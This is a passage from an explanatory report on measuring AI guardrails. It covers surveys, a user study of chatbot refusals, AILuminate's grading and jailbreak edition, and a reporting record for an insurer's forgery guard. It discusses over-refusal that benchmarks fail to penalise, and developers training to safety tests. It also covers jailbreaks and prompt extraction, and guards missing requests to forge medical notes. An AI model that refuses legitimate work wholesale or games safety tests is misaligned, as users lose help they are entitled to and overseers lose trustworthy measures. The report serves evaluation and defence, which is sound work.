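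Participants gave over-reliance the highest risk rating of the five, above hallucination. They mostly blamed human factors: inexperience, time pressure, exhaustion, and a weaker sense of responsibility when a machine shares the decision. One manager explained that when the tool works well, somebody skips a review, then another, and eventually the model is making decisions without anyone having agreed to it. The same could easily happen to the insurer's employees who approve draft answers about surgery.

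A majority therefore wanted language models to err towards false alarms and leave the final decision to a person. Earlier research on these teams had found the opposite worry, with analysts worn out by meaningless alerts. One participant said, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." The preference makes sense where a missed attack can be ruinous and a false alarm takes up a few minutes. But it may backfire, because more false alarms mean more fatigue, which participants also gave as one reason for trusting the model too much.

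The sample came mostly from Western Europe, and the people who volunteered may have been more enthusiastic about language models than their colleagues. But they had little reason to invent a gap between their advice and their practice. Security workers tend to be reluctant to admit skipping a check, so the gap in human review may be wider than it appeared in the interviews.

### What companies say they have

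Larger surveys of companies mostly cover which safeguards exist, and companies' answers depend on how the questions are worded. National Law Review reported on a survey in which 88.7 percent of executives said they had "safeguards and guardrails in place", but an executive whose company had only a written policy could have answered yes.

In Cybersecurity Insiders' *2026 AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026), only 23 percent of companies said they enforced AI security inline, at the moment of the action. Another 31 percent relied mainly on written policies and employees' compliance, and 11 percent had nothing in place. Netskope, which distributes the report, sells security products and benefits if readers feel exposed. Even so, the contrast with 88.7 percent is large, and only inline enforcement resembles a guardrail in the narrow sense.

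ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, has less to sell in this area, though it does offer AI training and certificates. In ISACA's *AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape* (2026), more than 3,400 professionals described their organisations' AI controls:

- 43 percent were completely or fairly confident that their organisation could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to leaders or regulators.
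- 56 percent did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident.
- 36 percent said people approved most AI-generated actions before they took effect, and 20 percent did not know how people oversaw such decisions.

The first answer is relevant to traceability, because explaining an incident requires the kind of record that the insurer lacked. According to a second summary of the poll by ISACA (2026), the share of organisations with a formal policy rose from 28 percent to 38 percent in a year, but a quarter still had no active policy.

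An organisation's confidence may be a poor indicator of how well it is protected. In AvePoint's *The State of AI 2026* (2026), more than four in five organisations were confident that they could prevent unauthorised access to data, yet between 62 and 72 percent of the confident ones reported AI-related incidents of unauthorised access. AvePoint sells data management software, so it has a commercial interest in this finding. The confidence could still be justified, because companies that monitor their systems well discover more incidents and may have good reason to be confident about the next one. Testing whether confidence reflects protection requires comparing confident companies' incident rate with that of companies that lacked confidence.

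None of these surveys asked for a miss rate, and many companies probably could not have given one. It is much easier to report that a guardrail exists than to say how often it fails. The product teams that van der Maden and colleagues interviewed had to judge qualities of a language model that were often hard to define.

### Which refusals users prefer

Surveys of the public rarely include questions about guardrails. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) covered 47 countries. According to Jersey Finance's *Global Study*, which summarises the results, 46 percent of people were willing to trust AI systems and 43 percent thought current regulation adequate. These figures may not reflect views on guardrails, because a person could distrust AI companies and their regulators without ever having encountered a filter.

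Most people encounter a guardrail as a refusal. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested how people react to different kinds of refusal. The study recruited 480 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person made two requests to each of four simulated chatbots, which produced 3,840 rated responses. The requests involved offensive language, dangerous or sensitive topics, false information and privacy.

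Before each request, participants read a motive to adopt. Someone asking for classic jokes, for example, might be collecting them for a coffee-table book or looking for material to offend people. The requests came in pairs, one innocent and one malicious. The chatbot fully answered one and gave the other one of four kinds of refusal, refusing the malicious request in some pairs and the innocent one in others. Participants then rated the response on seven-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness, transparency and frustration.

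The table applies the five kinds of response to the hypothetical member who wants a new injury date on a doctor's note.

| Kind of response | Possible reply from the insurer's chatbot |
|---|---|
| Direct refusal | "I can't do that." |
| Refusal with a reason | "I can't change medical documents, because claims depend on them." |
| Redirection | "I can't change the date, but I can explain how to ask your clinic for a correction." |
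| Partial help | "A doctor's note usually gives the date of injury, the diagnosis and a signature." |
| Full help | The altered note |

Participants liked full help best and direct refusal least. Among the refusals, they preferred partial help, which lowered ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction by less than half as much as a direct refusal did. Giving reasons and redirecting fell in between, and giving reasons did slightly better, especially on transparency.

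The motive made almost no difference to people's ratings overall. The strongest predictor was whether the response matched what the participant had expected. But participants rated the match after reading the response, at the same time as they rated their satisfaction, so those who were pleased with an answer may simply have rated it highly on both. The differences between kinds of refusal are firmer evidence, because the researchers assigned which kind participants saw.

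Developers seem to be training models away from partial help, the kind of refusal that people prefer. Zheng and colleagues found that nine language models seldom gave partial help when they declined a request. They also had six models score responses, and these often ranked partial help last. Five of the six were reward models, which developers use in training to mark good and bad answers. All of the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

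### Why a popular refusal may be unsafe

Participants preferred full help even when they were role-playing someone with a malicious motive. If an insurer tuned its chatbot only for user satisfaction, the chatbot would therefore end up complying with a request to alter a doctor's note.

The experiment also could not show that partial help is safe, because Zheng and colleagues, for ethical reasons, screened every response to make sure it was harmless. A model that improvises partial help on a dangerous subject might include the one detail someone needs to cause harm. Someone could also combine general answers from many conversations, which can't be detected by rating a single response.

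Another drawback of partial help is that it is, by definition, deliberately vague and doesn't state a refusal, so that it appears cooperative. In the insurer's case, a forger learns only what any doctor's note looks like, which does little harm. But an honest member whose note has the wrong date never finds out that the chatbot won't correct it, or that the clinic can. Redirection would serve this member much better, although participants rated it lower. For a suicidal member, a pleasant but vague reply could be dangerous.

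The insurer could still use the finding where the danger is low. For instance, when it won't recommend a dose, it could give general information about the medicine and say clearly that a pharmacist can advise on the rest. It should then check how members rate the reply and also whether they go on to call the pharmacist, which would mean the refusal worked. The study used single exchanges and paid participants from one country, who may not have faithfully acted out the motives they were given, so real members may react differently.

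### Why belief and measurement differ

Most of a guardrail's misses go unnoticed. At the insurer's chosen threshold, its hypothetical forgery guard raises about ten false alarms for every bad request it misses. Staff who review the alarms see every false one, but a missed request raises no alarm and looks like ordinary traffic. They could easily conclude that the guard is a nuisance and also that nothing gets past it. This difference in visibility follows from how a guard works, but none of the surveys or interviews tested whether it affects what people believe. The security staff are a partial counterexample, since they feared misses most. They are trained to look for attacks that raised no alarm, and the insurer's claims staff may not have been.

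There is better evidence for the effect of seeing false alarms every day. Zheng and colleagues' experiment showed that every kind of refusal lowers people's satisfaction and their willingness to use the chatbot again. Among security teams, earlier research reviewed by Thurner and colleagues links false alarms to burnout and overlooked threats, although a 2019 study by Kokulu and colleagues found that staff did not regard false alarms as a main problem. These studies tested how false alarms and refusals affect people's mood and performance, but did not test whether they also lead people to underrate a guardrail's accuracy.

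Sellers add to the difference by choosing what to publish. Carson, Luong and Seifert (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, argue that AI companies disclose selectively, promoting their products as authoritative while disclaiming responsibility for errors. Their examples concern training data more than guardrails, but Bengio and colleagues also report that developers have incentives to withhold important information. Enkrypt AI, which sells guardrails, ranked its own product partly on tests it had written. Selective disclosure is therefore well documented, but its effect on buyers' beliefs is still a guess, and sceptical buyers may give sellers' figures little weight.

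People may also trust fluent answers more than they should. Carson and colleagues argue this from existing research, not from an experiment of their own. Some of the security staff argued it from experience, and one warned that a model's explanation can be persuasive even when it is wrong. That would be a problem for guardrails that show their reasoning or cite a source to reassure the reader. Bengio and colleagues cite early evidence that reliance on AI tools encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough scrutiny. This evidence supports the general idea but doesn't isolate fluency as the cause. Thurner and colleagues propose an experiment that could do so. Senior and junior analysts would assess alerts under time pressure, with and without a language model, while the researchers varied the reasoning, citations and confidence levels the model displayed.

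The insurer can run a smaller experiment of its own. Before the final test of its forgery guard, it can ask the staff who work with the guard to write down what share of forgeries they think it misses. If they guess 2 percent and the test finds 10 percent, they have underestimated the misses by a factor of five. The insurer could then show half of the staff the requests the guard missed and the other half only its false alarms, and ask everyone to estimate the miss rate for the next test.

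## The case for common terms and benchmarks

Company surveys about guardrails are hard to interpret partly because one executive may use the word for a written policy and another for a running filter. The documents that companies consult for advice have the same problem. Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, extracted 831 measures for reducing AI risk from 13 widely discussed documents published between 2023 and 2025. All 13 recommended risk management but defined it differently. Some definitions stressed governance, for example, and others monitoring after launch. In an earlier survey of AI experts, 26 percent answered "I don't know" about enterprise risk management, more than for any other practice. The 13 documents also use "red teaming" for different activities by different people.

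Tests are just as fragmented. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, only 12 of which had been used on leading models by March 2024. That count is old, but even studies that share a benchmark may not produce comparable results. *A Systematic Literature Review on LLM Defenses Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreaking* (Correia, Achjian and colleagues, 2026) covers 88 studies and describes three that all used Llama 2 and the same attack method, source of harmful requests and measure of success. Their attack success rates differed before anyone added a defence, because the researchers had used different subsets of the data, model variants and settings. A buyer therefore couldn't attribute differences in the final results to the defences alone.

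### One guard, three filing systems

The hypothetical insurer's forgery guard flags requests to forge or alter medical documents. The insurer could look it up in Saeri and colleagues' taxonomy, Correia and colleagues' extension of NIST's terms, or IBM's Risk Atlas, described in *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025).

| System | What it sorts | Where the forgery guard belongs |
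|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues' taxonomy | Measures, by type | Technical and security: "model safety engineering" or "content safety controls" |
| Correia and colleagues' extension of NIST | Defences, mostly by the stage at which they act | Deployment-time interventions: input/output filtering |
| IBM's Risk Atlas | Risks, by where they originate | A "detector" linked to the risks it addresses |

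Saeri and colleagues' taxonomy lists "input/output filtering systems" under one heading and "content filtering mechanisms" under another, so the guard fits under either. Two insurers could buy the same guard and report it differently. A regulator counting content safety controls would then credit only one of them.

The taxonomy is still useful as a checklist. Saeri and colleagues sorted the measures from four documents, tested the result on a new document and revised it, repeating the process three times. The final version has four categories and 23 subcategories, which cover all but 16 of the 831 measures. Operational processes such as testing and monitoring account for 36 percent, governance and oversight for 30 percent, transparency and accountability for 21 percent, and technical and security measures for 12 percent. The two subcategories that mention filters contain 60 measures, or about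 7 percent. An insurer that had bought only a filter would see how much else the documents recommend, including a way for users to appeal. But the counts only show how often documents propose a measure, and the taxonomy does not assess how well any measure works.

IBM's approach lets organisations keep their own terms. Its Risk Atlas groups risks by whether they arise from a model's input, its inference (the process of running it), its output or non-technical causes. The accompanying software, Risk Atlas Nexus, stores several published lists of risks and the links between them. A company that has classified its systems under one list can use these links to find related entries in another. For instance, hallucination is linked to NIST's "confabulation" and to "overreliance" in a list from OWASP, a software security organisation.

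These links show that two risks are related, not that they are the same. Confabulation is a model's behavior and overreliance is its user's, so a grounding check could reduce confabulation without reducing overreliance. Bagehorn and colleagues don't test whether the links help anyone choose a better guardrail.

Correia and colleagues examined seven earlier reviews, none of which used terms from NIST or any other established framework. They instead adopted the vocabulary of a NIST report on attacks against AI, published in March 2025, and added categories for defences that did not fit. This makes it easier for the next review to add to theirs. However, they point out that "direct prompt injection" and "direct prompting attack" are synonyms in some parts of the NIST report, while elsewhere one is a subset of the other.

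ISO, the international standards body, is also updating its AI terminology standard, ISO/IEC 22989. The forthcoming update, as quoted by the non-profit industry consortium MLCommons, describes jailbreaking as a user's instructions making a system do something its developers did not intend. NIST mainly reserves the word for bypassing safeguards to enable misuse. If a member got the insurer's chatbot to reveal its hidden instructions, that would be a jailbreak under ISO's wording, but NIST would call it prompt extraction. A supplier's "jailbreak detection rate" could therefore change with the definition, even if the guard stayed the same.

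### How AILuminate grades a chatbot

MLCommons runs AILuminate, a family of safety benchmarks for general-purpose chatbots. The main test has four steps.

1. Experts define 12 hazards and what counts as a violation of each. The hazards include suicide and self-harm, non-violent crimes, privacy, and specialised advice.
2. The tester sends the chatbot prompts written to imitate hazardous situations. Each language has 12,000 public prompts for practice and 12,000 hidden ones for the official test. MLCommons mixes public and private prompts to prevent gaming.
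3. A group of specially trained evaluation models decides which responses violate the standard.
4. The benchmark compares the share of violating responses with that of a reference system, which combines the results of the two safest open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters.

MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, a later edition that adds attacks designed to get past safeguards, also gives the grade boundaries as percentages. Judging by these boundaries, about 15.4 percent of the reference system's responses violated the standard.

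| Grade | Violations compared with the reference system | Violating responses in the jailbreak edition |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Fixed goal, whatever the reference | Under 0.1% |
| Very Good | Less than half as many | 0.1% to 7.7% |
| Good | Half to one and a half times as many | 7.7% to 23.1% |
| Fair | More than one and a half times as many | 23.1% to 46.3% |
| Poor | More than three times as many | Over 46.3% |

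In that edition, a chatbot could violate the standard in more than a fifth of its responses and still get a Good.

The models named in the main English test results of MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* date from 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got Very Good and GPT-4o got Good. The most useful result for a guardrail buyer is that Mistral Large got Fair alone and Good with a filter on its output. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that several frontier models got Good or Very Good under ordinary use but every model did worse under attack. In the jailbreak edition, 35 of 39 unnamed systems dropped at least one grade. MLCommons planned to release version 1.0 of that edition in early 2026, but in June its overview still listed the version 0.5 draft.

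The insurer would learn little from a good AILuminate grade about the four failures in its chatbot's first week. AILuminate should cover the forged doctor's note, which falls under non-violent crimes. But its self-harm hazard covers responses that enable, encourage or endorse self-harm, and a link to a claims form does none of these. The false promise of 30 physiotherapy visits might count as unqualified financial or medical advice, but a disclaimer would be enough to clear it. The benchmark doesn't test whether the system keeps records.

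AILuminate also doesn't penalize over-refusal. A chatbot that refused every request would produce no violating responses and should get a grade of Excellent. Mistral Large's grade rose with a filter, but the grade doesn't show how many harmless answers the filter blocked.

The automated judge adds further uncertainty. MLCommons reports a "false safe" rate of 17.1 percent and a "false unsafe" rate of 29.7 percent for the judge in the jailbreak edition, without saying what these are percentages of. The published rates probably come from a harder set of responses or use a different denominator, because three systems got Very Good with the same judge before the attacks. If the judge wrongly flagged 29.7 percent of all harmless responses, even a perfectly safe system would appear to violate the standard that often and could do no better than Fair. MLCommons accepts that the judge is not yet accurate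 enough for high-stakes decisions.

### Standards work in 2026

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, but it does not measure how often a particular filter fails. In February, MLCommons (2026) announced an assurance programme to help fill the gap between such standards and technical performance. KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm support the programme.

Governments are working on tests too. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reported in July that Chinese authorities had started to build a benchmark covering risks such as hallucinations and data leaks. A network of government institutes issued evaluation guidance the same month. The network includes members from the United States, the European Union, Japan and Kenya, but not China, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best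 practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Buyers could therefore end up with at least two official approaches to testing.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, comes closer to a standard for guardrails themselves. It proposes a "Minimal Standard for Safeguards" made up entirely of defences that some leading developers already use. Developers would therefore find it hard to call this standard impractical, but it can't require a defence that no developer uses yet.

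### What shared measures make possible

The insurer could compare suppliers far more easily if they all tested on the same cases and reported the same types of error rate. Now it has to work out each supplier's misses and false alarms from different scores, and sometimes can't.

Shared measures also let organizations combine their test results. An insurer that finds no misses in a test of 300 bad requests can rule out only miss rates above about 1 percent. Ten insurers that pooled such tests could rule out rates above about 0.1 percent, but only if they tested the same version at the same threshold, used the same definition of forgery and drew their requests from similar populations.

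Regulators need agreed measures to write enforceable rules. An inspector can check compliance with a rule about the miss rate on a defined test, but not with one that only says "use adequate guardrails". Weidinger and colleagues point to car safety, where a 1966 US law led to a national testing agency and mandatory standards. The agency later estimated that vehicle safety measures had saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012.

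The comparison has limits, which Weidinger and colleagues partly acknowledge. A car has a fairly clear purpose and a crash is easy to recognise, but a general-purpose chatbot can do so many tasks that it is much harder to decide what to measure. A guardrail with one defined job, such as catching forged notes, is more like a seat belt, so the case for a common test is stronger for it than for chatbots as a whole.

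### Do benchmark scores predict real use?

Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) argue in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* that good benchmark results often don't lead to real benefits. They collect cases from education, healthcare, software and law, and identify three causes. Testers measure something convenient instead of what matters, such as an answer's fluency instead of its accuracy. They measure performance once and assume it will last, and they report averages that hide failures for particular groups.

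One widely used hospital system for predicting sepsis did well in internal tests, but in use it missed 67 percent of cases while raising alerts for 18 percent of patients. This is a serious warning about relying on a developer's tests, though the system was not generative AI. Mondal and Bhardwaj also collected examples of failure, so their cases show that systems can score well in tests and do poorly in use, but not how often this happens.

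Their alternative is to measure what changes for people. They define utility as:

utility = capability after using the system − capability before

They calculate this separately for each kind of user, goal and period. The "before" figure can also be replaced by what the same people could do without the system during the same period. For the insurer, capability could be the share of members who correctly understand their cover a month after asking. Suppose a new grounding check raises this share by 10 percentage points among English speakers, who ask 90 percent of the questions, but lowers it by 4 points among Spanish speakers, who ask the rest. The average rises by 8.6 points, so an insurer that looked only at the average would miss the harm to Spanish speakers.

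Supporters of benchmarks can reply that such a study takes months, and the supplier may replace the guard before it ends. Mondal and Bhardwaj suggest using simulated users to speed up the study, but they concede that a simulator may miss the same problems as the system it is testing, so they would first check simulators against data from real deployments. Their framework has only hypothetical worked examples so far, including one about a coding assistant, so its cost and reliability remain unknown.

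The two sides disagree less than the paper's title suggests. Mondal and Bhardwaj call benchmark performance "necessary but not sufficient" where a system's failures have real consequences. Weidinger and colleagues want developers to compare benchmark results with what happens after launch and use the differences to improve the benchmark. The insurer can follow both pieces of advice by using a common benchmark to narrow thirty guards to three, then measuring what those three do for its own members.

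### Training to the test, and tests that age

Once a score affects sales, developers have a reason to raise it in ways that don't make their products safer. AILuminate's hidden prompts prevent developers from memorising the official test, but developers can still train on the 12,000 practice prompts and learn the style they share with the hidden ones. One hallucination detector seems to have learned the style of artificial errors in much the same way. A large gap between practice and official scores would reveal memorisation, but a guard that had learned the shared style would do well on both.

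Hidden prompts also make it harder for outsiders to find bad questions. An organiser could reduce this problem by letting independent auditors examine the prompts in confidence. Ai2's *BenchMIRT*, a method released in September 2026, analyses benchmarks prompt by prompt to find out which abilities they measure. An audit using such a method could show, for example, that some questions in a safety test mostly measure reading ability.

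Replacing old prompts keeps a test difficult but makes new results harder to compare with old ones. AILuminate's relative grades have a similar drawback. A system with 7 percent violating responses gets Very Good when the reference rate is 15.4 percent. If better small models brought the reference rate down to 4 percent, the same system would drop to Fair without having changed. Relative grades are reasonable for a buyer choosing among current products but confusing for one tracking a single product over time. Publishing the raw rate and the benchmark version with each grade would serve both buyers.

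Organisers can also rerun older systems on each new version, but reruns cost money. Weidinger and colleagues report that one run of Stanford's HELM benchmark on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and used 20,000 hours of computing on specialised chips for the open ones. Small guard models should be much cheaper to rerun.

Car safety tests also changed without losing their value. Weidinger and colleagues describe how Europe's idea of a safe car expanded to include protecting pedestrians and cyclists. A car that passed an older test might not be safe by the newer standard, but regulators had a shared test to improve.

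### Whose idea of harm?

A single international score can't settle what counts as harmful everywhere. The same words may be insulting in one dialect and friendly in another, and advice suitable for an adult may be unsuitable for a child. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues ran 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models and found that the rankings changed with the benchmark, the user's age and the weight given to each measure. Weidinger and colleagues reject "one size fits all" evaluation for similar reasons, and note that choosing what to measure favours some concerns over others.

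This objection is stronger against a universal ranking than against common methods. A clinic in Kenya and an insurer in Texas can use different test cases and still calculate recall the same way. They can also agree to report results separately for each language. Where their local rules differ, each can state its own in its report, so that readers know why the same answer passed in one place and failed in the other.

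Who controls a benchmark also matters. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* lists people from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the contributors to its working group, and AILuminate has graded models from all five companies. Their staff have relevant expertise, and MLCommons also involves universities and civil society groups, but readers should know about the connection. Developers can also keep their models out of the results. MLCommons names three models, from xAI, Tencent and Nvidia, that qualified for testing but are missing from the results because their providers prohibited benchmarking or asked MLCommons to leave them out.

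### A minimum reporting record

A short standard record would address several of these objections without requiring everyone to use the same test. Correia and colleagues recommend that researchers disclose whether test data are synthetic, whether a person or a model judged the results, and how many harmless prompts the defence blocked. The record below adds the other details a buyer would need, with all entries describing the insurer's hypothetical forgery guard.

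| Item | Entry | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Risk definition | A user gets the chatbot to produce or alter a medical document that could support a false claim | Guards that share a label may detect different things |
| Test population | 400 bad requests from past investigations or written by staff; 2,000 harmless requests from real traffic; English text only, no uploads | The cases may not resemble the buyer's |
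| Threshold | 0.83, chosen on 20,000 other harmless requests to flag 1 in 1,000 | A guard can catch more simply by flagging more |
| Both error rates | Missed 40 of 400 bad requests (10%, plausible range 7% to 13%); flagged 2 of 2,000 harmless ones (0.1%, plausible range 0.01% to 0.36%) | One good rate can hide a bad one |
| Judge | Two employees who could not see the guard's scores, with a third to settle disputes; kappa of 0.38 on a trial batch | Unreliable labels make both error rates unreliable |
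| Versions | Guard 2.1, the chat model's exact identifier, version 14 of the insurer's instructions, and the test date | Results expire when the system changes |
| Who paid | The insurer; the supplier did not see the test cases | The tester may benefit from a good result |

The record makes several weaknesses easy to spot. The insurer has not tested Spanish requests or uploaded files, even though a forger is likely to upload a note. The reviewers' low agreement on the trial batch suggests they needed a clearer rule before labelling the final cases.

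The measured false alarm rate of 0.1 percent meets the insurer's target, but with only 2,000 harmless cases, the true rate could be as high as 0.36 percent. In one million requests, 1,000 of them bad, a rate of 0.36 percent would produce about 3,600 false alarms instead of 1,000. Only one alarm in five would be correct, compared with almost half at the target rate.

Misses should be reported separately from successful attacks, because the model may itself refuse many of the requests that get past the guard. Correia and colleagues consider this unnecessary because they treat the two as equivalent, which is true only if every missed request succeeds. The insurer should therefore add that the number of usable forged documents fell from 60 to 12 when it switched the guard on.

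A company could still run ten tests and publish only the best result. To prevent this, Mondal and Bhardwaj propose registering the test plan before deployment, including the outcomes, the comparison and the groups whose results will be reported separately. The insurer could give its auditor the risk definition, the test population and the target error rates before anyone runs the final test. Afterwards, the auditor could check that the published record matches the plan.
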